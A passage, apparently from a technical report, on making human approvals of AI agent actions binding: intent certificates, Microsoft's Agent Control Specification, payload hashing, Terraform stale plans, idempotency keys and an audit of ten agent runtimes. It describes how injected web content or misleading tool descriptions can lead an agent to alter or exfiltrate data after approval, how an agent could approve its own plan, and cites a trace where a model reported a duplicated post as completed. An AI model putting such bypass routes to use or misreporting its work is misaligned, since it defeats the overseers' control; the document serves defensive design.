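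Wang designed both the system and the benchmark, and withheld OSuite's production parsers, policy thresholds and customer rules. Outsiders can run the public tests but can't check how the product would handle their own commands. The paper presents the scores as regression evidence for a representative set of cases, warns that developers could overfit a fixed set, and proposes that independent reviewers submit their own bypass attempts. Until they do, the benchmark shows that the approach can work on known rewrites but doesn't estimate how often it fails on new ones.

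### Intent certificates

CAVA compares one action with another, whereas *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that compares an action with what the user asked for. (Chu Wang is not the Wang who designed CAVA.) The gateway turns the user's request into an *intent certificate*, a short-lived record of the kinds of action, resources and effects that the request justifies. It derives the certificate only from the user's authenticated message and trusted data about the request, so an instruction inside an attachment can't legitimately add anything to it.

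The gateway first hides tools that the request doesn't need. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway applies this test:

Consistent(C, t, x, ê) = [Class(t) ⊆ I⁺] ∧ [Class(t) ∩ I⁻ = ∅] ∧ B_R(x) ∧ B_E(ê)

In this formula, C is the certificate, *t* the tool, *x* the payload and ê a cautious estimate of the effect. Suppose the manager writes, "Order 20 monitors from V-118 for at most 5,200 euros." The conditions then mean:

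- The tool's class, creating an order, is among the allowed classes I⁺.
- The class is not among the denied classes I⁻, such as deleting or exporting data.
- The payload stays within the resource limits B_R, which name V-118.
- The estimated effect stays within the effect limits B_E, which cap the quantity and the total.

The cap is the same as in the AP2 example, so an order at 255 euros a monitor is consistent with her request. An order at 265 euros exceeds the cap, so the gateway rejects the call or prompts for clarification. A consistent call may still need review if it is risky or if the gateway's reading of the request is uncertain.

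This resembles a bounded approval, except that software infers the limits from the manager's sentence and she never signs them. Zhu and Wang tested how well three open-weight language models do this, with 55 requests each. The models identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the right resource limits, such as whom to order from, in only 18% to 58%.

Mixed units are also a problem. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an entry with an amount of 23.50, and the gateway should reject a payload of 2350. But 2350 would be correct for a tool that expects cents.

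In a larger test, the models both wrote the certificates and planned the actions. The results combine 198 trials of attacks or ambiguous requests with 108 trials of harmless tasks:

| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action executed | 0 of 198 |
| Unsafe action accepted as a draft for review | 40 of 198 |
| Harmless task completed without review | 0 of 108 |
| Harmless task turned into a draft for review | 36 of 108 |

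The zero in the first row is much less impressive given the zero in the third, because a system that completes no harmless tasks has few opportunities to complete a harmful one. The certificates also ran on top of OpenPort, an earlier gateway design by the same authors and colleagues that already sends risky changes to review. The study had no matching trials with OpenPort alone, so it can't show how much the certificates added.

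Of the 40 unsafe drafts, 24 involved an inflated amount that the certificate allowed because its limits were missing or weak. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led the agent to a call that looked like an ordinary creation. Enforcement worked when the limits were correct. With certificates the authors wrote by hand, the gateway exposed no unjustified high-risk tool and accepted no inconsistent action in 74 attack or ambiguous cases. The authors also wrote the test tasks, which all used synthetic data.

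Zhu and Wang then rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules for the limits. Unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, but harmless drafts also fell, from 36 to 15. Because they wrote the stricter rules after looking at the failures, the improvement may not carry over to new requests.

### What is lost when the comparison is not equality

Like a bounded approval, a consistency check accepts every payload within the limits. If the manager has reviewed an order for 4,800 euros and the agent then substitutes one for 5,100, the check does not detect the change, because both orders are consistent with her request. An attacker who influences the agent can therefore make any change that stays within the limits. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that stopping an attack that alters details inside an authorised high-risk action requires other defences.

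Consistency is also harder for others to verify. A vendor or auditor can repeat an equality check with the payload, the canonicalisation rules and the approved hash, but to repeat a consistency check they need the certificate, the classification of every tool and the method for estimating effects, all in the versions the gateway used.

The guarantee depends on more assumptions as well. Zhu and Wang prove that an executed action stays within the user's request if three conditions hold:

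- Every action passes through the gateway.
- The certificate permits nothing beyond the request.
- The actual effect stays within the estimate.

An equality check also needs the first condition, but it can detect a change to the payload without interpreting a sentence or predicting an effect. If the second or third condition fails, the only remaining guarantee is that the agent can't exceed the permissions the company originally gave it. For a purchasing agent, those permissions may allow purchases from any approved vendor.

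A certificate also doesn't identify a single execution. The prototype's certificates expire after a set time, and Zhu and Wang say a production version should also make them expire once the action is completed. Without that change, two identical orders placed within a few minutes could both be consistent with one request, unless OpenPort's separate check for duplicates catches the second.

In return, the certificate can detect an error that a fingerprint can't. If the manager asks for 20 monitors and the agent proposes 200 from the start, the fingerprints match, but a certificate with the right quantity limit would reject the proposal before the manager saw it.

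The execution-grant profile of Wu and colleagues requires both checks. Before the system permits the exact action, it checks that the action stays within the statement of the user's intent, which may leave some details open. An agent could therefore settle on 255 euros within the stated limits before the decision, but not afterwards. Wu and colleagues do not claim that the statement correctly represents what the manager wanted.

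## Sensitive data and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

An order can meet every limit on price, quantity and vendor and still send a customer list outside the company. To catch this, the gate must check what data the payload contains and who may receive it. Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026 for policies that make such checks. ACS is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, which also contains the ADR 0030 approval protocol. ACS is still in public preview, according to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, so details may change.

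### The check before a tool call

ACS only makes decisions. Another program, the *host*, runs the agent and enforces them, so it does the gate's work. At eight points in a session, the host sends ACS a snapshot of the situation, and ACS applies the company's policy and returns a verdict. The point that matters most for payloads is `pre_tool_call`, just before a tool runs. If the monitor order had a customer list attached, the policy's input might look like this:

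```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "value": { "vendor_id": "V-118", "total": 4800,
               "attachments": ["customers.csv"] }
  },
  "snapshot": { "ifc": { "source_labels": ["confidential"] } },
  "tool": { "name": "create_order", "clearance": "public" }
}
```

The source labels describe the data the agent has used, and the clearance describes the data the tool may receive, which here is only public data. ACS provides fields for both, but the company has to write the rule that compares them. ACS also keeps no memory between calls, so the policy can account for a customer list the agent read an hour ago only if the host recorded the read and included it in the snapshot.

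The verdicts have these meanings:

- `allow`: the host may proceed.
- `warn`: the host may proceed but records or displays a warning.
- `deny`: the host must block the call.
- `escalate`: the host must ask an approver, or block the call if there is none.

A policy can also redact data by removing or replacing part of the payload. In the June announcement, redaction is an effect that the host applies along with a verdict. The toolkit's version has a fifth verdict for redaction, `transform`, which gives the host an altered payload to use instead of the original.

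### Redacting before approval

Redaction changes the payload's bytes and therefore its hash. If the manager approves an order whose delivery note contains a customer's phone number, and the host then replaces the number with "[REDACTED]", the final payload no longer matches h(A). The gate blocks the order, even though the redaction only made it safer. Comparing the hashes before the redaction would avoid this false alarm, but then nobody would check the last change to the payload.

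That change can reverse a message's meaning. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* has a policy that looks for tracking codes in emails. When it finds one, it replaces the whole body with a fixed sentence saying that the case is ready, followed by a redacted code. This suits the tutorial's test email, but an email that contained a code and said the case was delayed would be sent saying the case was ready. A person who had approved the original would not have approved the message that was sent.

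A safer sequence is:

1. The host redacts the proposed action.
2. The gate canonicalises and hashes the redacted version.
3. The manager sees that version, with a mark wherever something is missing.
4. Before execution, the host runs the policy on the final payload again, and the gate hashes the result and compares it with h(A).

The approval and the hash then both refer to the redacted version. The manager can't judge the removed text, but V-118 won't receive it either. For step 4 to work, redacting the payload a second time must change nothing. The tutorial's rule meets this condition because its replacement text doesn't contain the code that triggers the rule. A language model might redact the same text differently each time, so a host that uses one should store its first output.

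If a value is masked only on the screen, the hash still has to cover the full value. For example, the manager may see only the last four digits of V-118's account number while the payment tool receives the full number.

The software also makes it hard to redact a call and escalate it at the same time. According to the *Agent Control Specification Python SDK*, the SDK doesn't apply any redaction attached to an `escalate` verdict, so the call runs with its original arguments once the approver allows it. If a policy author tried to remove the phone number and consult the manager in one verdict, the approved call would still include the number. The host needs two evaluations, one that redacts the call and another that escalates the redacted version.

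The approver's answer includes an *action identity*, which ties the answer to the call. The index in *Crate agent_control_specification_core* lists a function that computes this identity and one for canonical JSON, but not the fields that the identity covers, so a company should test the identity check before relying on it. Gervais recommends starting with a valid approval and then changing the destination, the file or the permissions. The system should refuse each altered request unless the approval explicitly allowed the change. If the manager needs hours to decide, the SDK can suspend the call, but the host has to resume it and make sure that it hasn't changed.

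### A customer list joins the monitor order

At 10:00, the agent proposes the monitor order with an empty list of attachments. The manager approves it, and the gate stores h(A). At 14:00, the agent adds `customers.csv`, perhaps because a page on V-118's website asked for references. The host runs the policy again before sending the order, and the result depends on the verdict:

- If the policy denies or escalates the call, the order stops, or the manager gets a new request that shows the attachment.
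- If the policy removes the attachment, the list is empty again. The payload has the same canonical form as at 10:00, so h(B) equals h(A) and the approved order goes out. Had the redaction left a marker in the list, the hashes would differ.
- If the policy allows the call because the file has the wrong label, the hashes differ and the gate still stops the order.

The fingerprint helps only because the agent added the file after the approval:

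| When the agent attaches the list | Correct label | Label too low |
|---|---|---|
| After approval | Policy and fingerprint both detect it | Only the fingerprint detects it |
| Before approval | Only the policy detects it | The manager has to notice it |

### Fields that the fingerprint has to cover

The agent doesn't need an attachment to send out the customer list. It could paste the names into the delivery note or copy a third party on an email. For payloads that carry data, the material fields therefore include at least these:

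| Field | What to hash | Change that would otherwise pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Every address in To, Cc and Bcc | A copy to an outside address |
| Attachments | Each file's name and a hash of its contents | New contents under the same name |
| Message | Subject and full body | The customer list pasted in as text |
| Destination | A stable identifier and its visibility | A private repository that has become public |
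| Access | What recipients may do, and until when | A view-only link that now allows editing |
| Data labels | Each item's label and the version of the labelling rules | A file reclassified as confidential |

The tutorial's policy blocks emails to one outside domain but checks only the `to` field, so it would allow a message addressed to a colleague and copied to that domain.

If the payload contains a link to a shared document, the hash of the link stays the same when someone edits the document. The gate can instead download the file, hash it and send that copy, so that edits made after the check don't affect what is sent.

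The audience of a chat channel can also change while the payload stays the same. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a prototype in which a policy fetches the current members of a Teams channel and looks for anyone who isn't allowed to read the message. Comparing sets of members works better here than comparing hashes, because the hash of the member list changes even when somebody leaves and fewer people will see the message. A gate could store the members at the time of approval and block the message only if somebody new has joined.

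### Where the labels come from

A hash of `customers.csv` shows whether the file has changed, but not whether it contains customer data. A label marking the data as sensitive has to come from a record of where the data came from (its *provenance*) or from a classifier that inspects the content.

Microsoft's prototype tracks provenance. Each piece of data gets a label for its integrity, such as trusted or untrusted, and one for its confidentiality, which can be a list of permitted readers. When the agent combines two sources, only people who could read both may read the result. In Microsoft's example, Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures, has also written to Alex. After Alex's agent reads both emails, the label on its reply is:

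{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without review. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the reply.

This method still works if the agent rewrites the customer list as a paragraph, because the label depends on what the agent read rather than on how the output is worded. For the same reason, it is often too strict. Microsoft's middleware for its Agent Framework gives a tool's output the most restrictive label among its inputs. If the agent had read the customer list for another task, the monitor order could get the same restriction, even if it mentioned no customers.

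The first labels can also be crude. GitHub's server for agents labels files and issues from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and those from private ones "private" and "trusted". *Package ifc*, the code that defines these labels, has a function for file contents, and its only input is whether the repository is private. The server would therefore label a password published by mistake as public, and a vendor's message pasted into a private repository as trusted.

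Classifiers can label data of unknown origin, but they make mistakes. *Data Flow Control* (2026), from DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, reports on language models that judged whether database queries complied with a policy. GPT 5.5 did better than Opus, but only because it rejected every query. DAPLab proposes fixed rules instead, such as one that keeps meal receipts out of an expense table if the business share is over 50%. The lab claims that its own method can bring enforcement accuracy to 100%. That claim concerns databases, where a rule can refer to a named column, whereas a delivery note has no column showing whether it contains customer data.

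### What a wrong label does to the gate

If a label is too low, the policy lets confidential data through. If it is too high, the gate stops harmless orders, and the error spreads to everything the agent derives from that data.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce many needless requests when sensitive payloads are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 orders contain customer data, and a classifier catches 90% of these but flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would catch nine of the ten and flag about 20 harmless orders, so around two-thirds of the requests to the manager would be false alarms.

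Integrity labels can matter even more. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages allows any message from a trusted context and checks the channel's members only when the context isn't trusted. If an untrusted web page were labeled "trusted", the policy would skip this confidentiality check as well.

ACS blocks the call if a classifier crashes, but it can't detect a wrong answer. A call with a missing label can also be allowed. In Rego, the language of Microsoft's examples, a rule that depends on a missing field doesn't apply, and the policy falls back on its default. That default is `allow` in the tutorial and `deny` in the Teams policy. A policy for sensitive data should use `deny`, so that an order without labels isn't treated as harmless.

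If the classifier labels the same file differently on the second run, the fingerprint's hash changes even though the order hasn't. The gate can avoid this by storing the label with the file's hash and reusing that label until the file or the labelling rules change.

### Hashing values that someone can guess

The fingerprint can leak data through logs. *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* states that, by default, ACS logs omit tool arguments and personal data but include the action identity. If a logged identifier is a plain hash of the arguments, someone reading the log may be able to recover the omitted values.

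Suppose a log contains the SHA-256 hash of V-118's IBAN, and a reader knows which German bank V-118 uses. The account number has ten digits, and the check digits follow from the rest, so there are ten billion candidates. A computer that tests a billion hashes per second would try them all in ten seconds. A phone number is about as easy to recover from its hash. Hashing the IBAN together with the rest of the order hardly helps if the reader already knows the other fields. Nobody could guess a whole customer list from its hash, but someone with a copy could hash it and compare the result with the log to confirm that the company had sent it.

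One defence is to use a keyed hash, since nobody without the key can test a guess. The other is to add a random value, called a *salt*, before hashing. The salt must be long and secret, like the nonce in Toraman's draft. If it were stored next to the hash, as it usually is in password systems, a reader could include it in every guess at the IBAN. The gate must also use the same salt for h(A) and h(B), or an unchanged order would fail the comparison.

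Both defences make it harder for outsiders to check the record:

| Method | Can a reader of the log test guesses? | What an auditor needs besides the payload | Does the same value always give the same hash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| Keyed hash | No | The key | Yes, under the same key |
| Secret salt for each record | No | That record's salt | No |

Outsiders have to be able to recompute Etcheverry and Ives's identifier, so a keyed hash wouldn't suit it. An auditor given the key could recompute the identifier, but could also test guesses against every other record that uses the same key.

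If each order has its own salt, the company can reveal one order and keep the others hidden. If it also salts each field separately, a tax auditor can check the total without learning the bank account, but can no longer tell from the hashes alone that two payments went to the same account. The company must keep each salt for as long as anyone might dispute the order, because nobody can check the hash without it.

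## Terraform plans and idempotency keys, where time and state change

An order can go wrong even if its payload never changes, because the approval is too old, the vendor's record has changed, or the same request arrives twice. Engineers dealt with these problems long before AI agents. Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and networks, rejects a reviewed plan if its own records have changed since the plan was made, and payment services such as Stripe recognise a repeated request.

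### How a saved Terraform plan works

Terraform comes from the company HashiCorp. Engineers describe the servers, databases and firewall rules they want in configuration files, and Terraform keeps its own record of what exists, called the *state*. A reviewed change takes three commands:

1. `terraform plan -out=tfplan` reads the existing infrastructure, compares it with the configuration and saves the necessary changes in a file.
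2. `terraform show tfplan` prints those changes for a reviewer.
3. `terraform apply tfplan` carries them out.

According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, applying a saved plan file guarantees that the changes Terraform makes match the approved ones, even if it applies them later or on another machine. The file works like the copy of an approved action that a gate stores. It contains the configuration, the input values, the earlier state, and each object's values before and after the change.

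A plan is also more specific than the configuration behind it. In HashiCorp's example, the configuration specifies the most recent Ubuntu image, and the plan records the identifier of one particular image. The server gets that image even if a newer one comes out before the plan is applied. The plan marks values that don't exist yet, such as a new server's network address, as "known after apply".

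Terraform applies a saved plan without prompting for confirmation. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that passing the plan file counts as approval, even if the plan deletes resources. An agent that can run `terraform apply` on a saved plan can therefore approve its own plan, so the gate has to hold the cloud credentials and check the file before applying it.

### When a plan goes stale

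Suppose a colleague applies another plan while the first is waiting for review. Terraform then refuses the first with the error "Saved plan is stale". On HashiCorp's forum, kansberry, in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, asked how Terraform decides this. Another user answered that it compares two fields in the plan with the same fields in the latest state:

- `serial` is a number that increases whenever Terraform saves a new version of the state.
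- `lineage` identifies the series to which those versions belong.

Both fields must match exactly. Without `lineage`, version 41 of a state rebuilt from scratch could be mistaken for version 41 of the old one. A run that changes nothing should leave both fields unchanged. But kansberry saw the error after such a run, and the answer doesn't explain why.

A plan's age does not affect this comparison. HCP Terraform, the hosted version, discards a saved plan if the state changes before somebody confirms the plan. HashiCorp's *Run modes and options* adds that the service may also discard a plan that nobody confirms within a few weeks. That is far longer than the five minutes Tsipursky suggests for an approval, but the state check makes a long wait less risky.

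Applying one change invalidates every other plan made against the same state, so HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends having only one plan outstanding at a time. Another forum thread, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, suggests finding what changed by printing the old plan, making a new one and comparing the two texts. A gate could show the reviewer that comparison so she needs to reread only the lines that differ.

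### Binding an approval to a record's version

Other approvals can use the same method. The gate stores h(A) together with the version number of the record the action depends on, and executes the action only if that number is still the same. For the monitor order, that record would be V-118's entry in the company's vendor database. If the entry is at version 41 when the manager approves the order and somebody then edits the bank account, the entry moves to version 42 and the gate doesn't execute the order.

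A version number counts only changes made through the system that maintains it. If an engineer opens a firewall port by hand in the cloud provider's console, Terraform saves no new state, so the plan still appears current. According to *terraform workflow*, a page of notes on a personal site, Terraform applies a saved plan without refreshing or recalculating anything. HashiCorp offers separate detection of such *drift*, meaning changes made outside Terraform's regular process. But according to HashiCorp's *Continuous validation*, this detection misses settings Terraform doesn't manage and objects created entirely outside Terraform.

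Terraform also can't detect whether the credentials used for planning and for applying belong to the same cloud account. A reviewer could approve a plan for a test account and Terraform could then apply it to production, so the approval should include the account.

Like the state hash in Fatmi's system, a version check can stop an order over an unrelated change, such as a correction to V-118's phone number. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares version checks with *predicate checks*, which run at the moment of the write and test the facts that make an action acceptable. In the paper's example, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. An audit update and a failed validation both raise the snapshot's version, but only the failed validation makes promotion unsafe, and only a predicate check can distinguish the two.

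For the monitors, the predicate might be that V-118's account is the one the manager approved and that V-118 isn't on the company's list of blocked vendors:

| Change after approval | Version of V-118's record | Predicate check |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account changes | Stops the order | Stops the order |
| Somebody corrects the phone number | Stops the order | Passes |
| Account changes, then changes back | Stops the order | Passes |
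| V-118 joins the list of blocked vendors, a separate record | Passes | Stops the order |
| The office no longer needs monitors | Passes | Passes |

The third row matters because two changes to an account in one afternoon may be a sign of fraud, and a predicate check tests only the final value. It is probably worth storing a version number just for the bank details field.

A predicate check also depends on someone listing the right facts. Lilienthal and Hong automated a similar task by giving GPT-4o every ordered pair of tools in an environment and asking whether the pair could form a vulnerable sequence of check and use. Their monitor halts an agent that reaches such a sequence. A company could use the same question to draft a list of records to check, but a person should review the list for gaps.

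### How a service recognises a retry

None of these checks shows whether an order is safe to resend after the connection drops. An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. An *idempotency key* is a unique value that the client generates for a request and sends with every attempt, so that the service can recognise a retry.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company handles these keys in version 1 of its API:

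- When a key is new, Stripe runs the request and saves the response.
- When the key and the parameters match an earlier request, Stripe returns the saved response without running anything.
- When the key matches but the parameters differ, Stripe returns an error.

The last rule dates from September 2015. Before then, reusing a key caused an error only if the second request went to a different API endpoint, according to Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015).

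Stripe can remove an idempotency key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a later request with the same key as new. A gate that retries a payment after a weekend could therefore pay twice.

Version 1 also replays saved server errors, so another attempt with the same key gets the same error. Version 2 tries to complete failed work instead. An agent that gets the same error repeatedly might generate a new key, and Stripe could not then connect the new request with the old one.

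### The draft standard and its five fingerprints

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a common format for these keys. It is an IETF working group draft, unlike the individual drafts on action digests, but it isn't yet a standard. Version 08 is dated 22 October 2026 and expires on 25 April 2027. The wording on how a service should respond to a retry is still open for discussion.

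The draft lets a service combine the key with an *idempotency fingerprint*, which the service computes from the payload. It lists five approaches:

| Approach | What it means for the monitor order |
|---|---|
| Checksum of the whole payload | Detects every change, including a harmless reordering of fields unless the service canonicalises first |
| Checksum of selected elements | With only vendor and total selected, misses an attached customer list |
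| Comparison of every field | Detects every change and can name the field, but the service must keep the values |
| Comparison of selected fields | Can name a changed field, but misses the fields left out |
| Request digest or signature | Depends on what the digest or signature covers |

If the client signs each attempt separately with a randomised scheme such as ECDSA, two identical orders will have different signatures, and a service that compares the signatures would reject a legitimate retry.

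If a service leaves a field out when it compares requests with the same idempotency key, it can treat a changed request as a retry. Suppose it compares only the vendor, and the agent reuses a key after raising the quantity from 20 monitors to 200. The service returns the response to the first order. The order stays at 20, but the agent may report that it ordered 200. At an approval gate, the same omission would let the order for 200 through.

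The draft recommends status code 422 for a changed payload and 409 for a retry that arrives while the first attempt is still running. After a 409, the client can wait and send the same request again. Chargebee, a billing service, uses both codes, but it also returns 422 for invalid or missing data. The agent's software therefore has to read the error message as well as the status code.

### The monitor order with a ten-minute expiry

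Suppose the manager approves the order at 10:00, and the approval expires at 10:10. If the agent submits the order at 10:12, the gate refuses it, even though h(B) equals h(A). The gate should use its own clock, because an agent that supplied the time could extend its own approval.

Suppose the gate sends the order at 10:01. V-118 accepts it, but the network loses the reply. A single-use approval would normally rule out another attempt. Here the gate can safely resend the order with the same idempotency key, because V-118 will return its saved reply instead of creating a second order. The approval should therefore cover one key rather than one network request.

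If V-118 doesn't support keys, the gate can look for the order before it retries, but this is less reliable. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) reports a trace in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. The agent listed the recent posts and published again, and then the first attempt took effect, leaving two posts. The agent reported the task as completed. In another trace, the same model had attached a key to a Mastodon post, and an immediate retry after a timeout produced only one post.

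If the timeout lasts past 10:10, the gate can still query V-118 about the first attempt, but it should get a new decision before resending the order. If the manager approves the same order again, the gate should reuse the old key so that the order isn't placed twice if the first attempt arrives late. If she has changed the order, the old key no longer applies, and someone has to resolve the first order before the gate sends the new one.

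A fresh timestamp can cause a false alarm or a duplicate order when the agent retries an unchanged order. Suppose the agent's software adds a `requested_at` field to the order and updates it on each attempt. If the fingerprint covers that field, the gate stops the retry. If V-118 compares whole payloads, it returns a 422. These errors are a nuisance, but they don't cause a purchase. Including the timestamp in the idempotency key is dangerous because each retry then gets a new key, and V-118 may ship 40 monitors.

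*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a rounded time to limit this problem:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

With ten-minute buckets, every attempt between 10:00 and 10:10 has the same key. But if the software recomputes the key for each attempt, a retry 30 seconds later falls into the next bucket about 5% of the time (30 seconds out of 600). Two identical orders within one bucket would also share a key, the same problem as with Fatmi's lookup by hash. It is simpler to generate a random key when the manager approves and store it with the approval. A random key is also hard to guess, and Jena and colleagues warn that attackers who guess a key may be able to fetch another client's saved response.

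Suppose V-118's quote of 240 euros is valid until 10:05. At 10:07 the approval is still valid and the payload hasn't changed, but the quote has expired. V-118 might reject the order, or accept it and charge 255 euros. The gate should therefore refuse the order once either the approval or the quote expires, which here means after 10:05. If the payload contains only a quote number, the gate should also hash the price, because V-118 could attach a new price to the same number.

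### Which time fields belong in the hash

A time belongs in the hash if the tool acts on it, and in the approval's conditions if the gate acts on it. A timestamp used only to trace a request belongs in neither.

| Time field | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Hash | It changes what the company receives |
| Scheduled date of a payment or email | Hash | The tool follows it |
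| Expiry of the approval | Conditions | The gate compares it with the clock |
| End of the price quote | Conditions | An extension by V-118 doesn't change the order |
| Time of this attempt | Log only | It differs on every retry |

The approver or the gate should sign the conditions together with h(A), so that the agent can't extend the expiry.

The schema should convert relative dates to calendar dates before the manager sees them, just as a Terraform plan replaces "most recent image" with an identifier. "Deliver in 17 days" has the same hash on 1 December and on 4 December, but the monitors would arrive on the 18th in one case and the 21st in the other.

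### What a short expiry costs when reviewers are slow

A ten-minute limit can apply to the time before the decision or the time after it. Ten minutes is usually plenty after the decision, because the gate can execute the action at once, but it would be too short for most human reviewers to reach a decision.

Data on purchase approvals is scarce, but code review gives some idea of how long approvals take. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents. Their median response time rose from 3.9 hours in early reviews to 13.5 hours in later ones. They also approved more often, so the longer delay may reflect a backlog rather than closer reading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that at one company in 2026, the slowest tenth of changes that got a substantive human review took about 73 hours or more from start to finish.

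A state check also becomes costly over such periods. Suppose that changes to the relevant record occur at random, on average once every 24 hours. The chance that an action goes stale during a review of T hours is then 1 − e^(−T/24), and the average number of reviews before one finishes in time is e^(T/24):

| Length of review | Chance of going stale | Average number of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 hours | 15% | 1.2 |
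| 13.5 hours | 43% | 1.8 |
| 73 hours | 95% | 21 |

Real changes cluster in working hours, so these figures are only a guide. But few people would review the same change 21 times. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company where the share of merged changes that got a substantive review fell from about 48% to 21% as volume grew, because the company routed work around the reviewers. Approvals that keep expiring add to that volume.

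Most of the delay comes from requests waiting unread in a queue. The gate can leave requests open for days and update each one when the manager opens it, by making a fresh Terraform plan or getting a new quote from V-118. It then computes h(A) from the updated version. The action can go stale only while she is reading, and letting the approval expire ten minutes after her decision causes little trouble.

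## Agent frameworks that pause for approval and then resume

A manager may take hours to review an agent's action, and the program running the agent may restart in the meantime. Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, so save the paused run, including the pending tool call, and load it again after the manager decides. If somebody edits the saved run, or the framework rebuilds the call from it differently, the call that runs may not be the one the manager approved.

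### How three frameworks pause

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a developer marks a tool as needing approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes what happens when the model calls that tool:

1. The model produces the call, which has its own call ID.
2. The SDK looks for a stored decision on the call. If there is none, it pauses and returns the tool's name and arguments.
3. The developer's program saves the run, for example in a database, and shows the call to the manager.
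4. After her decision, the program loads the run, marks the call as approved or rejected, and resumes.

Her approval applies to one call ID unless the program sets `always_approve`. With that setting, it is in effect a bounded approval that covers every later call to the same tool during the run, whatever the arguments, and it survives saving and reloading. For `create_order`, that would include an order for 200 chairs from another vendor.

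LangGraph, made by the company LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of steps called nodes. A node pauses by calling `interrupt()`, and a component called a checkpointer saves the state under a thread ID. To resume, a program supplies the thread ID and an answer, such as `True`. LangChain warns that the node then restarts from its beginning, not from the line where it paused.

This restart could change an order even without an attacker. If a single node gets the price from V-118, builds the order and then pauses, it repeats these steps after the manager answers. The second price might be 255 euros, and the node would apply her approval to an order she hasn't seen. LangChain recommends re-reading prices after a long pause anyway, which is sensible as long as the program compares the new price with the approved one and requests new approval if hers doesn't cover it.

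In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a tool can pause and request confirmation. The answer, which may arrive through a web API, should include the request's ID. If the developer has enabled ADK's feature for resuming stopped agents, the answer must also identify the original invocation, or ADK starts a new one. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* calls the confirmation feature experimental and lists two storage services it doesn't support, including the database service. A company that expects long waits should check that its paused runs survive a restart.

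### Matching an answer to a call

LangChain also offers a ready-made approval component for LangGraph agents. By default, it lists all the pending calls from one model turn and requires the decisions in the same order. A program that sorted the list for display and returned the decisions in that order could approve the wrong call. A newer mode gives each call its own request and identifier. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* recommends this mode for new agents and says it will become the default in the next major release.

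Developers can give the component a rule for deciding which calls need approval, and the component applies the rule again when the run resumes. If the rule no longer requires approval, the tool runs even if the manager rejected the call. For example, if a rule pauses orders only outside office hours, an order paused at 19:00 would go out when the run resumes at 9:00 the next morning, even if the manager rejected it. To prevent this, the rule should depend only on the call's arguments, and the arguments must not change during the pause.

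Matching an approval answer to the correct call doesn't guarantee that the action executed is the one approved, because a call ID such as "V-118" is only a name, and the arguments stored under it can change.

### The audit of ten runtimes

In the October 2026 study that tested AP2, Kodathala and colleagues also audited how ten agent runtimes handle this. They wrote a test program for each runtime and replaced the language model with a stub so that the results would not depend on a model's behaviour. They ran nine of the runtimes and only read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They also wrote manual tests for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but did not run them.

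The audit considers three parties who might change the arguments:

- the approver, whose edits are legitimate and don't count as a fault;
- anyone who can call the documented function for resuming a run;
- anyone who can write to the store where the framework keeps paused runs.

A runtime passes if only the approver can change what executes. It gets a partial result if someone with write access to the store can also do so, and fails if the power to resume a run is enough. The audit examined two approval features each in CrewAI and AutoGen, which makes twelve rows in all. It could measure binding in eight of them:

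| Runtime | Result | Arguments that execute after approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | The approved ones; the SDK rejects others |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, approval function | Pass | Exactly the approved code |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | Those that the server kept during the pause |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | The approved ones, unless someone rewrites the session store |
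| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | Whatever the thread state contains at that moment |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | Whatever the thread state contains at that moment |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | Those in the message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, tool hook | Fail, low severity | Those left by the last hook |

The OpenAI SDK ties each call ID to one canonical payload. If a run resumes with the same ID but different arguments, the SDK does not continue the run. This has the same effect as comparing h(B) with h(A), and Microsoft's ADR 0030 code handles a changed action similarly. The April 2026 version of OpenAI's guide explains only the call ID, so the evidence that the SDK also compares payloads comes from the audit's test.

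ADK rejected all five mismatched confirmations that the auditors sent. Its weakness is the session store, which matters if the agent or other software can write to it.

LangGraph, Agno and Pydantic AI check that someone approved a tool call, but not that its arguments match the ones on the manager's screen. They take the arguments from the current state or message history. In CrewAI, developers can install *hooks*, pieces of code that run before a tool call. One hook can ask for approval, and a later one can still change the approved order. The low severity rating seems fair, since the company normally chooses its own hooks.

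*Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) found mismatches between approved and executed actions in released products, not just in test programs. It reports that displaying the complete action for approval and checking for an exact match at the time of execution stopped the attacks tested.

### Where the comparison belongs

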